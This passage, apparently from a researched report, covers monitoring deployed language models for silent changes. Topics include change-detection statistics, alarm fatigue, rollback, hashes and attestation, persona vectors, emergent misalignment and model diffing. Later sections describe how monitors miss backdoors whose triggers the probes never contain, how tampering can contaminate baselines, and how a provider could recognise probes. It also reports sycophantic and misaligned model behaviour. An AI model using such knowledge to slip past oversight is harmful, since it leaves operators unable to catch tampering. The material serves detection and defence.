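This treats the hourly tests as independent. If neighboring tests share data, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in clusters. How often the model changes is also uncertain. At the border-input study's rate of 2.4 changes per year, about 22% of the alarms would be real.

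At the lower rate, half the alarms are real at a significance level of about 1 in 10,000. Testing less often also helps. One test a day at the 0.1% level produces a false alarm about once in three years, and about 70% of alarms are real, but a change can go unnoticed for up to a day longer.

### Many measurements and many endpoints

Suppose a company tracks 20 measurements, such as refusals, hedging and answer length, on each of 50 endpoints, and tests each measurement every hour. At the 0.1% significance level, those 1,000 hourly tests produce an average of one false alarm an hour. At 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, the company should expect about 43 real changes a year.

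To keep the chance of any false alarm in a given hour at 5% with the Bonferroni correction, the company has to run each of the 1,000 tests at a level of 0.005%. But a 5% chance every hour still means up to 438 hours a year with a false alarm, on average. To keep the chance at 5% for the whole year, the company has to divide 5% by 8.76 million tests, which gives a level of about 6 in a billion.

Some tests can't produce a p-value that small. If a shuffling test compares ten old readings with ten new ones, there are only 184,756 ways to divide them, and swapping the two groups gives the same result, so the p-value can't be lower than about 1 in 92,000. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when measurements move together, as refusals and answer length often do. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, also note that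 when tests are repeated over time, the error rate is wrong without a correction, and a simple correction that ignores the dependence between tests is too conservative.

A less strict goal is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the $k$-th smallest of $m$ p-values with a limit of $kq/m$, where $q$ is the acceptable share. It reports every change up to the largest p-value that is at or below its limit. Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.05. With $q$ at 5%, the limits for those four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure reports all four, while Bonferroni would report only the first.

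This works for one batch of tests, but a monitor keeps testing indefinitely. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a detector with a finite average run length can't keep the false discovery rate below 100% in the worst case. If no endpoint ever changes, a false alarm will still come eventually, and every detection reported at that moment will be false. Some methods control the false discovery rate over unlimited time, but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that their thresholds keep rising, so they can take very long to detect a late change.

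Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise, which they call error over patience. It divides the error rate by the expected length of monitoring:

$$\text{EOP} = \sup \frac{\text{error rate at time } \tau}{E[\tau]}$$

The supremum covers every set of change times and every rule for deciding when to stop and report. If the company accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over a year of hourly checks, it needs an EOP of at most 0.1/8,760, or 1 in 87,600. The method gives each endpoint an e-detector, the running measure of evidence that Shin and colleagues introduced. If only one of the 50 endpoints shows strong evidence of a change, that evidence must reach 50 × 87,600, or about 4.4 million. If five do, each needs only a fifth as much, which helps when a provider updates several endpoints on the same day.

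Watching 50 endpoints instead of one raises the threshold from 87,600 to 4.4 million, but lengthens the detection delay by only about a third. This is because the evidence multiplies with each observation after a change, so the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold.

### Twelve standard deviations and a floor

In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues used a simpler rule. Every hour, they measured the gap between an endpoint's log probabilities over the last day and those over the day before. They reported a change only if this gap was greater than 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the mean of the endpoint's previous 100 gaps.

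The relative limit prevents false alarms on noisy endpoints. Suppose an endpoint spreads its requests over several kinds of hardware, and its gaps average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The limit is then 2.3, well above the usual fluctuations. An odd persona has no effect because the rule compares the endpoint only with itself.

The floor of 1.0 matters on steady endpoints. If the gaps average 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the relative limit is only 0.15, and a trivial change would exceed it. A gap of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have changed by an average factor of about 2.7, as when a token falls from 30% to 11%.

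Both limits make the rule miss some changes. On the noisy endpoint, a change that produced a gap of 2 would go unreported. On the steady endpoint, a gap of 0.4 would be 37 standard deviations above the mean and almost certainly a real change, but the floor would still suppress it. The rule is therefore far less sensitive than the method was on the TinyChange benchmark.

Nobody knows how the gaps are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, a threshold of 12 standard deviations is oddly high, since chance would almost never produce even eight. Without any assumption about the distribution, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that a value at least 12 standard deviations above the mean has a probability of at most 1 in 145, which would allow 60 false alarms a year. The real figure is presumably much lower, but Chauvin and colleagues had no record of true changes to check it against.

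As with any rolling baseline, the running figures should leave out the last day or two of readings. After a sudden change, the gap grows for 24 hours, and if those readings count toward the standard deviation, they raise the limit too. On a steady endpoint, the gap would then exceed 12 standard deviations only for the first three hours, when it is at most an eighth of its full size and may still be under the floor.

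The four-day persistence rule that Chauvin and colleagues used for border inputs filters out brief disturbances, but it would have missed the Grok incidents of May and July 2025, which lasted less than a day.

### Which changes deserve an alarm

Chauvin and colleagues designed both methods to react to any change, however small. They argue that any systematic change in a model's output can affect reproducibility, so providers should disclose it. A researcher who ran half an experiment before a change and half after it may have to start again, even if the changed model is just as good. Regulators usually assess a system once and assume that the provider keeps serving the same one. An outsider also can't know in advance which behavior a change will affect, and a small shift in probabilities may be the only visible sign of a serious change.

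Podkopaev and Ramdas take the opposite view. They argue that a warning should mean that performance has become worse by more than a stated tolerance, because unnecessary alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run. They were mainly concerned with changes in the data a model receives, but the argument applies equally to changes in the model. Their test estimates the error rate before deployment and again as answers come in, and raises an alarm when

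$$L_t > U + \epsilon$$

Here $U$ is an upper confidence bound on the original error rate, $L_t$ is a lower confidence bound on the current one, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Suppose a model originally got 10% of its answers wrong, $U$ is 12%, and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm then goes off once $L_t$ exceeds 17%. The bounds remain valid however often the monitor checks. If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen limit.

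One version of this approach is slow to detect a change that comes late, because it compares the original error rate with the average since monitoring began. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this version, as do Podkopaev and Ramdas when conditions keep shifting. Suppose a model gets 10% of answers wrong for 300 days and then 30%. The average takes another 100 days to exceed 15%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm when any one of the tests does.

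The larger problem is that a tolerance protects only the behaviors someone has thought to measure, and at OpenAI these did not include flattery. Xie's design makes this choice explicit by first defining the quantity that matters and then checking whether it stays stable. Tracking many behaviors doesn't fully solve this, because Richter and colleagues leave open how to set a tolerance for several at once.

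Richter and colleagues suggest that the right tolerance for change depends on who is monitoring the model. A development team that keeps fine-tuning its own model expects some change and wants to hear only about drastic side effects. A regulator that has certified a model may want to allow little or no change.

The two sides also disagree less than it seems, because disclosing a change is less disruptive than raising an alarm. A provider can list every change in a public changelog without interrupting anyone. Users can similarly record the date of every change they detect, so that researchers can look it up later, and alert a person only when a behavior they care about has changed.

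### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have found that staff who constantly hear alarms from monitors, most of them false or unimportant, stop noticing them. In a case that became public in 2010, a patient died after several low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Investigators concluded that this alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients, and 381,560 of them were audible. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Trained nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Even true alarms often required no action. Of 168 correct alarms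 for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

Some of the excess came from patients whose hearts were always unusual. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can last for years, set off repeated alarms in patients already known to have it. Bundle branch block, a conduction fault that alters the shape of every heartbeat, made the software mistake ordinary beats for dangerous ones. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors sound the atrial fibrillation alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops. Similarly, a monitor for a model that always hedges should raise an alarm only when the hedging starts or stops.

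People quickly learn to ignore alarms that are often false, or to answer them more slowly, according to psychology experiments cited in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. In a later study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital. Fewer than 1% of the alarms required action, and nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). But the delays harmed none of the 100 patients, and Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses had been good at predicting which alarms would matter. Ignoring most alarms can be sensible when people have other information, but someone watching a dashboard of statistics about an AI model usually has much less of it than a nurse who knows the child.

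Adapting alarm limits to each patient has had mixed results. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) compared the two months before and the two months after the introduction of software that detects when a nurse keeps silencing the same alarm and offers to change the limit. The targeted alarms fell by 4.7% overall. Heart rate alarms fell by 9.3% and blood pressure alarms by 15.9%, while oxygen alarms hardly changed. No alarm-related injuries occurred in either period. The study had no control group, and some of its authors worked for Philips, which makes the software.

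Personal limits can also increase the number of alarms. *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* (van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2021) replayed recordings from 39 surgical patients under different alarm rules. The standard limits produced about one alarm per patient every two days, 59% of them false, and gave early warning of 7 of 18 complications. Limits based on each patient's first 24 hours gave early warning of more complications but produced several times as many alarms. One likely reason is that a single day right after surgery is a poor sample of a patient's normal range. A monitor that sets an AI model's limits from one day of probes could raise too many alarms for the same reason.

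In the same simulation, requiring an abnormal reading to last longer reduced alarms but missed more complications. The only change that reduced alarms without missing more complications was a lower limit for breathing rate at night, when people naturally breathe more slowly. These comparisons are rough because they rest on 39 patients and 18 complications, but they suggest that correcting for a known cycle works better than widening the limits.

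Larger reductions are possible when someone keeps adjusting the alarm limits. *The impact of wearable continuous vital sign monitoring on deterioration detection* describes a team that reviewed its alarms every few days and reduced them from 11.41 to 2.01 per patient per day. In another trial, a doctor visited the wards daily to adjust the limits, but two patients still withdrew because of false alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites a study in which adjusting heart and breathing limits by about 15% cut unnecessary alarms by up to 43%, but it urges caution about such findings.

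A lower alarm count doesn't prove that a monitor is better, since turning the monitor off would reduce the count to zero. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns that reducing alarms is not enough if important ones arrive late, and that results from bedside monitors are not direct evidence about other alert systems. That caution applies to AI monitoring too. Based on the hospital studies, people are likely to neglect a monitor if only 9% of its alarms are real, but the studies can't show how quickly this would happen with nine or ten alarms a year instead of 187 a day.

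### Putting a price on the threshold

A monitor can choose its threshold by adding up what false alarms and late detection cost in a year:

$$\text{Yearly cost} = A\,c_F + \lambda\,T\,c_D$$

The monitor raises $A$ false alarms a year, and each costs $c_F$. The model changes $\lambda$ times a year, the monitor takes an average of $T$ days to detect each change, and each day of delay costs $c_D$. A higher threshold reduces $A$ but increases $T$.

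For CUSUM with one measurement a day and a threshold of $h$, $A$ is at most $365e^{-h}$ and $T$ is roughly $h/D$, where $D$ is the average daily growth of the sum after a change. Using these values and setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives the best number of false alarms:

$$A = \frac{\lambda\,c_D}{D\,c_F}$$

Take the model that hedges 38% of the time, and suppose its rate falls by 3 points, so that $D$ is 0.9. If the cause is a harmless shift in tone, the fall is a minor nuisance. If someone has tampered with the model, the same fall may be the only visible sign. With invented costs, the best thresholds are:

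| | Harmless tone shift | Suspected tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Real changes per year | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cost per day of delay | $10 | $50,000 |
| Cost per false alarm | $500 | $2,000 |
| Best number of false alarms | 1 in 45 years | 2.8 per year |
| Threshold $h$ | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Average delay | 11 days | 5 days |

Tampering is ten times rarer in this example, but it is worth accepting 125 times as many false alarms to catch it. This only cuts the detection delay by about half, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the costs. If five days is too long to leave a tampered model running, lowering the threshold further won't help much, and detecting it sooner requires a measurement that reacts faster. Hourly border-input probes cost a few dollars a year and might reveal the change on the first day, which would save more than $20,000 a year at these prices.

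The formula also assumes that every false alarm does the same harm and that people act on every real one. With the tampering threshold, there would be about 28 false alarms for each real one. If staff learned to ignore alarms, the true delay would be much longer than five days. Such a low threshold is practical only if something filters the alarms before they reach a person.

### From a cheap probe to a rollback

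The usual way to filter out false alarms is to start with a cheap, sensitive test and follow up any alarm with progressively more expensive ones. Running the thorough tests all the time is hard to sustain. Chauvin and colleagues cite DailyBench, which ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

When the probe raises an alarm, the monitor repeats it on fresh data. It shouldn't reuse the readings that triggered the alarm, because it noticed them only for being extreme. Suppose the hourly probe uses the 0.1% level and the repeat uses the 1% level and catches 95% of real changes:

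| | Real alarms per year | False alarms per year | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.86 | 8.8 | 9% |
| After one repeat | 0.82 | 0.09 | 90% |

The calculation assumes that chance errors in the two tests are independent. If a busy server caused the first alarm, it may well cause another five minutes later, so it is safer to repeat the probe both immediately and at a quieter hour. Brief disturbances are common in hospitals too. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a study of newborns in Kenya, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less.

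Repeating the test can also miss an intermittent fault, such as the misrouting of a small share of Claude requests in 2025. The monitor should therefore record unconfirmed alarms. At the 0.1% level, an unchanged endpoint produces about 0.7 false alarms a month, so five alarms in one month would be suspicious even if no repeat confirmed a change.

After a confirmed alarm, the monitor runs its behavioral probes and compares the results with the model's own baseline, this time with a tolerance. Richter and colleagues propose their test for this kind of screening, since a few hundred prompts can show whether a full evaluation is worthwhile. If no behavior has moved beyond its tolerance, the monitor records the date and doesn't need to call anyone.

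If a behavior has changed or the probes are inconclusive, a reviewer reads old and new answers to the same prompts side by side, ideally without knowing which are which. The reviewer needs the authority to act on a vague concern, which the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off did not have. Reviewers should also see some pairs from periods when nothing changed, because if they report differences in those too, their judgment of the suspicious pairs is weak evidence.

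Only the operator can roll a model back, but a customer may be able to switch to an older version or another provider. After a rollback, users lose any improvements that came with the update. For a harmless change of tone, it makes sense to finish the review before rolling back. When tampering is suspected, each day of waiting may do more harm than an unnecessary rollback, so the operator should restore the last trusted version as soon as a repeat test confirms the alarm and let the reviewers work afterward. Before the rollback, the operator should save the suspect version and its logs for the investigators.

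## Working out what changed, and which changes go unseen

After a rollback, investigators still have to find out what changed, because restoring the old weights won't repair a faulty server or remove a line from the system prompt. The cause may be a serving fault, a change to the prompt or other software, altered weights, or a change in what users ask. The system's owner can inspect and test each part, but even an outsider who sees only the model's answers can rule out several causes.

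### Testing one part at a time

The easiest step is to replay the fixed probes. If refusals have risen in live traffic but the answers to the probes match the baseline, users are probably asking different questions. The monitor should also send the probes through the API with no system prompt. If these bare probes get the usual answers but the same questions in the product don't, the cause is in the system prompt, the settings or the software around the model. In April 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API was unaffected, which left the software around the model to investigate. This comparison requires a baseline of bare probes from before the alarm, and it isn't possible in a chatbot app, where the provider always adds its own prompt.

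If the bare probes have changed too, the next step is to compare providers and hardware. Suppose the hedging model's rate has fallen from 38% to 29% at one company but is still 38% at another that serves the same model. The likely cause is then the first company's servers or its copy of the weights. Even healthy servers differ slightly, so the monitor should compare each one with its own past. A developer may also release new weights to different companies on different days, so the comparison is worth repeating a week later.

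Individual readings can reveal a partial change that an average would hide. Suppose a token's log probability was always about −1.2, and now one reading in ten is −2.5 while the rest are still about −1.2. Some servers have probably changed and others haven't. The average would be the same, about −1.33, if the whole system had changed and every reading had moved to that value.

OpenAI went through many of these steps in October 2025, after users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team first simplified the system by removing more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn pieces of software on or off) and moving all OpenAI employees to the setup customers had. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer. They then ran evaluations on each type of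 hardware, found slight problems on some older machines and took those out of service.

The team also ruled out several possible causes. Its evaluations showed no harm from two months of prompt changes. Engineers compared the raw tokens that different software versions had sent to the model and found two extra newline characters, but concluded that these did not affect performance.

The investigation found several small causes and no large one. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, and evaluations showed that performance fell with each summary in a session. Over time, more sessions included these summaries. Users had also connected more outside tools, although OpenAI recommends simple setups. Part of the apparent decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used Codex.

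When the evidence points to the system prompt, the owner can remove its lines one at a time and rerun an evaluation after each removal, as Anthropic did to find the harmful brevity instruction. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 67%, the owner needs about 3,800 answers with the line and 3,800 without it. Testing 40 lines this way takes more than 150,000 answers, and at the 5% significance level about two harmless lines will appear harmful by chance. Removing half of the remaining candidate lines at a time takes only about six rounds, but one wrong result makes the owner search the wrong half.

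Prompt lines can also interact. According to Anthropic, the brevity instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Someone who added it alone to an older prompt might have found nothing wrong, so it makes sense to test a suspect line both by removing it from the new prompt and by adding it to the old one.

### Hashes, attestations and saved copies

An owner can check the weights directly by computing a hash, a short string that a fixed formula derives from a file. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a match with the hash from release day rules out an altered weight file. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash.

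An outsider can't compute the hash of a file on someone else's server, and a dishonest provider could report the old hash. Hardware attestation offers a way around this. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware signs a measurement of the software a machine loaded at launch. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so a remote customer can verify it.

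In one design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the measured software is an open-source server that hashes the weights it loads and adds the hash to the signed evidence. Customers never see the weights, but they can trust the hash because they can read the code that computed it. A certificate can then link the hash to the weights' benchmark scores. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) ties each answer to the weights, the system prompt and the input, so a customer could also detect an edited prompt.

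Attestation can show that the approved system is running, but the approved system may be faulty. Anthropic had deliberately deployed the code that exposed the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, so an attestation of that code would have been valid. The design in *Trusted Model Environment* hashes the weights only once, at startup, so it relies on the hardware to protect them in memory afterward.

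With a saved copy of the old system, the owner can separate a change in the model from a change in its traffic. For example, the model that hedges on 10% of programming questions and 60% of medical ones might go from hedging on 20% of all questions to 41%. The owner gives the saved copy a sample of last week's real questions, where privacy rules allow, and it hedges on 35% of them. The new mix of questions explains 15 points of the rise, and a change in the deployed model explains the other 6. The owner can then restore the old prompt, software or weights in the current system, one at a time, until the 6 points disappear.

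Each cause should leave its own combination of signs:

| Cause | Bare probes | Different servers | Weight hash | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving fault | Changed, sometimes only now and then | Often disagree | Same | Other hardware gives normal answers |
| Prompt or software change | Same | Agree | Same | Starts with a product release and ends when the owner undoes it |
| Altered weights | Changed | Agree once every server has the new weights | Different | Small shifts even on unrelated prompts |
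| Changed user traffic | Same | Agree | Same | The saved copy behaves the same way on recent questions |

A serving fault that affects every server equally can look from outside the same as altered weights, and then the only way to distinguish them is to check the hash or a saved copy. Several causes can also act at once, as they did in Codex.

### Reading a trait inside the model

If the weights have changed, their owner can examine the model's activations for clues about how its character has changed. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for this, called persona vectors, in research for Anthropic in 2025. Lu and colleagues also used activations to measure the default persona.

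*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the procedure. Researchers start with the name of a trait and a short description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". Another language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researchers average its activations over each answer at one layer of the network. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

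$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{a}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Researchers check that the vector captures the trait by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. With a sycophancy vector, the model's responses go from mildly agreeable to absurdly flattering as the multiple increases.

To measure a change after fine-tuning, the owner runs the same neutral prompts through the old and new versions and calculates how far the average activation has moved along the vector:

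$$\Delta = (\bar{h}_{\text{new}} - \bar{h}_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Suppose a layer had only two activations, though real ones have thousands. They average (5, 1) in flattering answers and (1, −2) in plain ones, so the persona vector, which is the difference between the two, is (4, 3) and has a length of 5. On neutral prompts, the old version averages (2, 1) and the new one (3, 3). The average has moved by (1, 2), and its movement along the persona vector is $(1 \times 4 + 2 \times 3)/5 = 2$. The total movement is about 2.2, so most of it is toward flattery.

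The prompts must be the same both times because, as Lu and colleagues found, a conversation can shift a model's activations without changing its weights. The same vector can probably be reused after later updates, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted early in a model's training still controlled the same traits in the finished model.

### Narrow training with broad effects

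Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can change a model's behavior in many others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also recommended dangerous actions in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model trained to delete files gave malicious answers to general questions. It suggests that such results occur because shifting the model along an existing "evil" direction is more efficient than teaching it one isolated habit.

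This spread helps a monitor because its probes don't have to be about the subject of the tampering. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well internal measurements detect emergent misalignment. They extracted vectors for seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on various datasets, saved a version every ten training steps, and measured its movement along each vector on 115 neutral prompts.

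They called a version dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. Four of the datasets served to fit a statistical model that predicts this percentage from the seven movements. The other three provided 468 new versions for the test, 217 of them dangerous:

| What the monitor measured | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
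| Movement along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Distance moved in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss (how badly the model fits its training data) | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits affected detection. Seven style traits, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous versions. The seven alignment traits raised only five false alarms, all in training runs that later became dangerous.

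Harmless training can also move a model a long way. Nghiem and colleagues trained some copies of each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and others on safe answers to the same questions. With Llama, the harmless copies moved 72% as far as the dangerous ones. But across all four models, fewer than 0.5% of the harmless copies' answers were misaligned, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for the dangerous copies. The monitor usually distinguished the two groups by the pattern of movement across the seven traits, missing 6.2% of the dangerous copies and flagging 0.9% of the harmless ones.

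The method rarely gives advance warning. Across 24 dangerous training runs, the alarm came before the behavior crossed the 6% threshold in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. But it takes less work than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint.

The detector also needs calibration for each model, much as a behavioral monitor needs each model's own baseline. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the detector fitted on the four smaller models to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous version. After they refitted it on that model's data, it missed 16.4% of them.

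### Comparing two versions without choosing a trait

An owner who measures seven traits can miss a change in an eighth. Model diffing avoids this by comparing the internals of two versions and looking for any difference. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They converted this difference into related words. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and its words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

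The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 altered models had been trained to do. After asking the models five questions, the agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent that had only the models' answers identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

These models were unusually easy cases because each had been trained on one narrow subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, and the broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or none. The 91% figure therefore applies better to narrow tampering than to an ordinary product update, which usually has many aims.

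Another method uses a crosscoder, a network that learns a shared dictionary of recurring patterns, called features, from two models' activations. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one model has. Without specifying what to look for, they compared Llama with Qwen and found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Qwen censored more when they strengthened its feature and less when they weakened it.

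Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. This is plausible because the method doesn't require anyone to suspect flattery in advance, but they didn't test it. In an artificial test where they knew the right answers, their crosscoder design found more of the real differences than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually raised more false alarms. They consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit. Someone would still have to check each flagged feature, and a routine update could produce many.

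Two versions of one model also differ much less than Llama and Qwen do. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found that existing crosscoders struggle with narrow fine-tuning, so they modified the method to focus on what changes between versions. Across ten altered models, the modified method isolated the internal directions that caused the new behavior. *Diff Mining* (2026) takes a simpler approach, comparing the scores that two versions give to possible next tokens across many texts and collecting the tokens that best characterize the difference. When a model had been fine-tuned on two topics, this approach could separate them.

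People without access to a model's internals may not be at a great disadvantage in working out what changed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares a method based on internal features with one in which a language model describes how two models behave differently. The two performed about equally well, and the language model's descriptions were usually more general. A customer who has stored last month's answers can therefore ask another model to list how this month's differ, then use new probes to confirm the differences.

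A steady persona is weak evidence that nobody has retrained a model, because retraining can leave the measured traits almost unchanged. *Objective Matters* (2026) tested Llama for dark personality traits after different kinds of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics shifted these traits noticeably only after 400,000 tokens or more. Training that penalizes the model for departing from its original answer probabilities caused almost no shift at any length.

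The choice of prompts can also hide a difference. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared Llama with copies fine-tuned to have particular personalities. The copies' activations differed clearly from Llama's on a personality questionnaire but not significantly on mathematics problems. This seems to conflict with the traces that Minder and colleagues found in random text. One possible explanation is that *Personality Vector* measured overall similarity, which can stay high despite a small, consistent shift, while Minder and colleagues averaged over thousands of texts to make such a shift easier to detect.

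### Faults that affect few requests

All of these methods need the monitor to reach the part of the system that has changed. If a fault affects a share $f$ of requests, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent probes meets it is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once when it affects a fraction $f$ of requests, a monitor needs $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1 - f)$ probes. The misrouting of Claude requests affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, so the number of probes needed fell from about 373 to 18. The Codex team found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A 95% chance of seeing that bug would take at least 1,197 sessions.

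A probe can trigger a fault without anyone noticing. If only one in ten affected answers looks wrong, the number of probes needed to notice a 0.8% fault rises to about 3,700. The number doesn't rise if the symptom is conspicuous, such as a Korean sentence at the end of an English answer.

The formula also assumes that each probe has an independent chance of reaching the fault. Suppose a provider keeps each account on one server, and 0.8% of accounts are on faulty ones. A monitor that sends 373 probes from one account has a 0.8% chance of reaching the fault, and sending more probes from that account won't raise it. Using 20 accounts raises the chance to about 15%, and reaching 95% takes 373 accounts.

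The monitor and some users may be getting different models. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guesses that the servers that received Claude's misrouted requests were running a version with somewhat different training. A user sent to those servers could have had repeated bad answers while every probe looked normal. Complaints that record which server produced the answer, as in OpenAI's feedback command, can therefore reveal a fault that probes miss. A provider could also recognize probes and treat them differently, though Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing so would hurt its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

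### Rare inputs and contaminated baselines

A backdoor won't change the behavior a monitor measures if the probes never contain its trigger. If a behavior appears in none of 7,200 answers, its rate on prompts of that kind is probably below about 0.04%, but it could still be 100% on a kind of prompt the monitor never sent. Internal monitoring doesn't solve this problem either. Nghiem and colleagues exclude deliberately hidden backdoors from the scope of their results.

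The monitor may still detect that someone has altered the weights, because training a backdoor into a model changes the hash of its weights and often shifts token probabilities on unrelated prompts. An unexplained change in the weights is therefore a reason to suspect tampering, even when every behavioral probe gives a normal result.

Rare conditions can hide accidental faults as well. The caching bug in Claude Code, which only idle sessions triggered, passed code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Reading the code can expose a condition that nobody thought to include in the probes, though this is a single case that Anthropic chose with hindsight.

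A baseline recorded after tampering captures the tampered model's behavior as normal, so later comparisons will show no change. If the owner then removes the tampering, the comparison will flag the repair as a change. A hash has the same weakness, since it shows only that the weights match the ones that were originally hashed.

Nghiem and colleagues further fine-tuned models that were already misaligned. The monitor they had calibrated on clean models never raised an alarm, probably because it measures how far a model has moved from its starting point and these models had little further to go. Recalibrating the monitor on misaligned models helped only partly. When the researchers also raised the threshold for counting a version as dangerous from 6% to 22% misaligned answers, the monitor still missed 21% of dangerous versions and flagged 10% of safe ones.

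The monitor therefore needs evidence from outside its own record. It can compare the model's hash with the one the developer published at release, and compare the model's answers with those of an older version that someone else has stored. For behavior that is harmful in any model, such as encouraging violence, it can also use a fixed limit, which a contaminated baseline doesn't affect.
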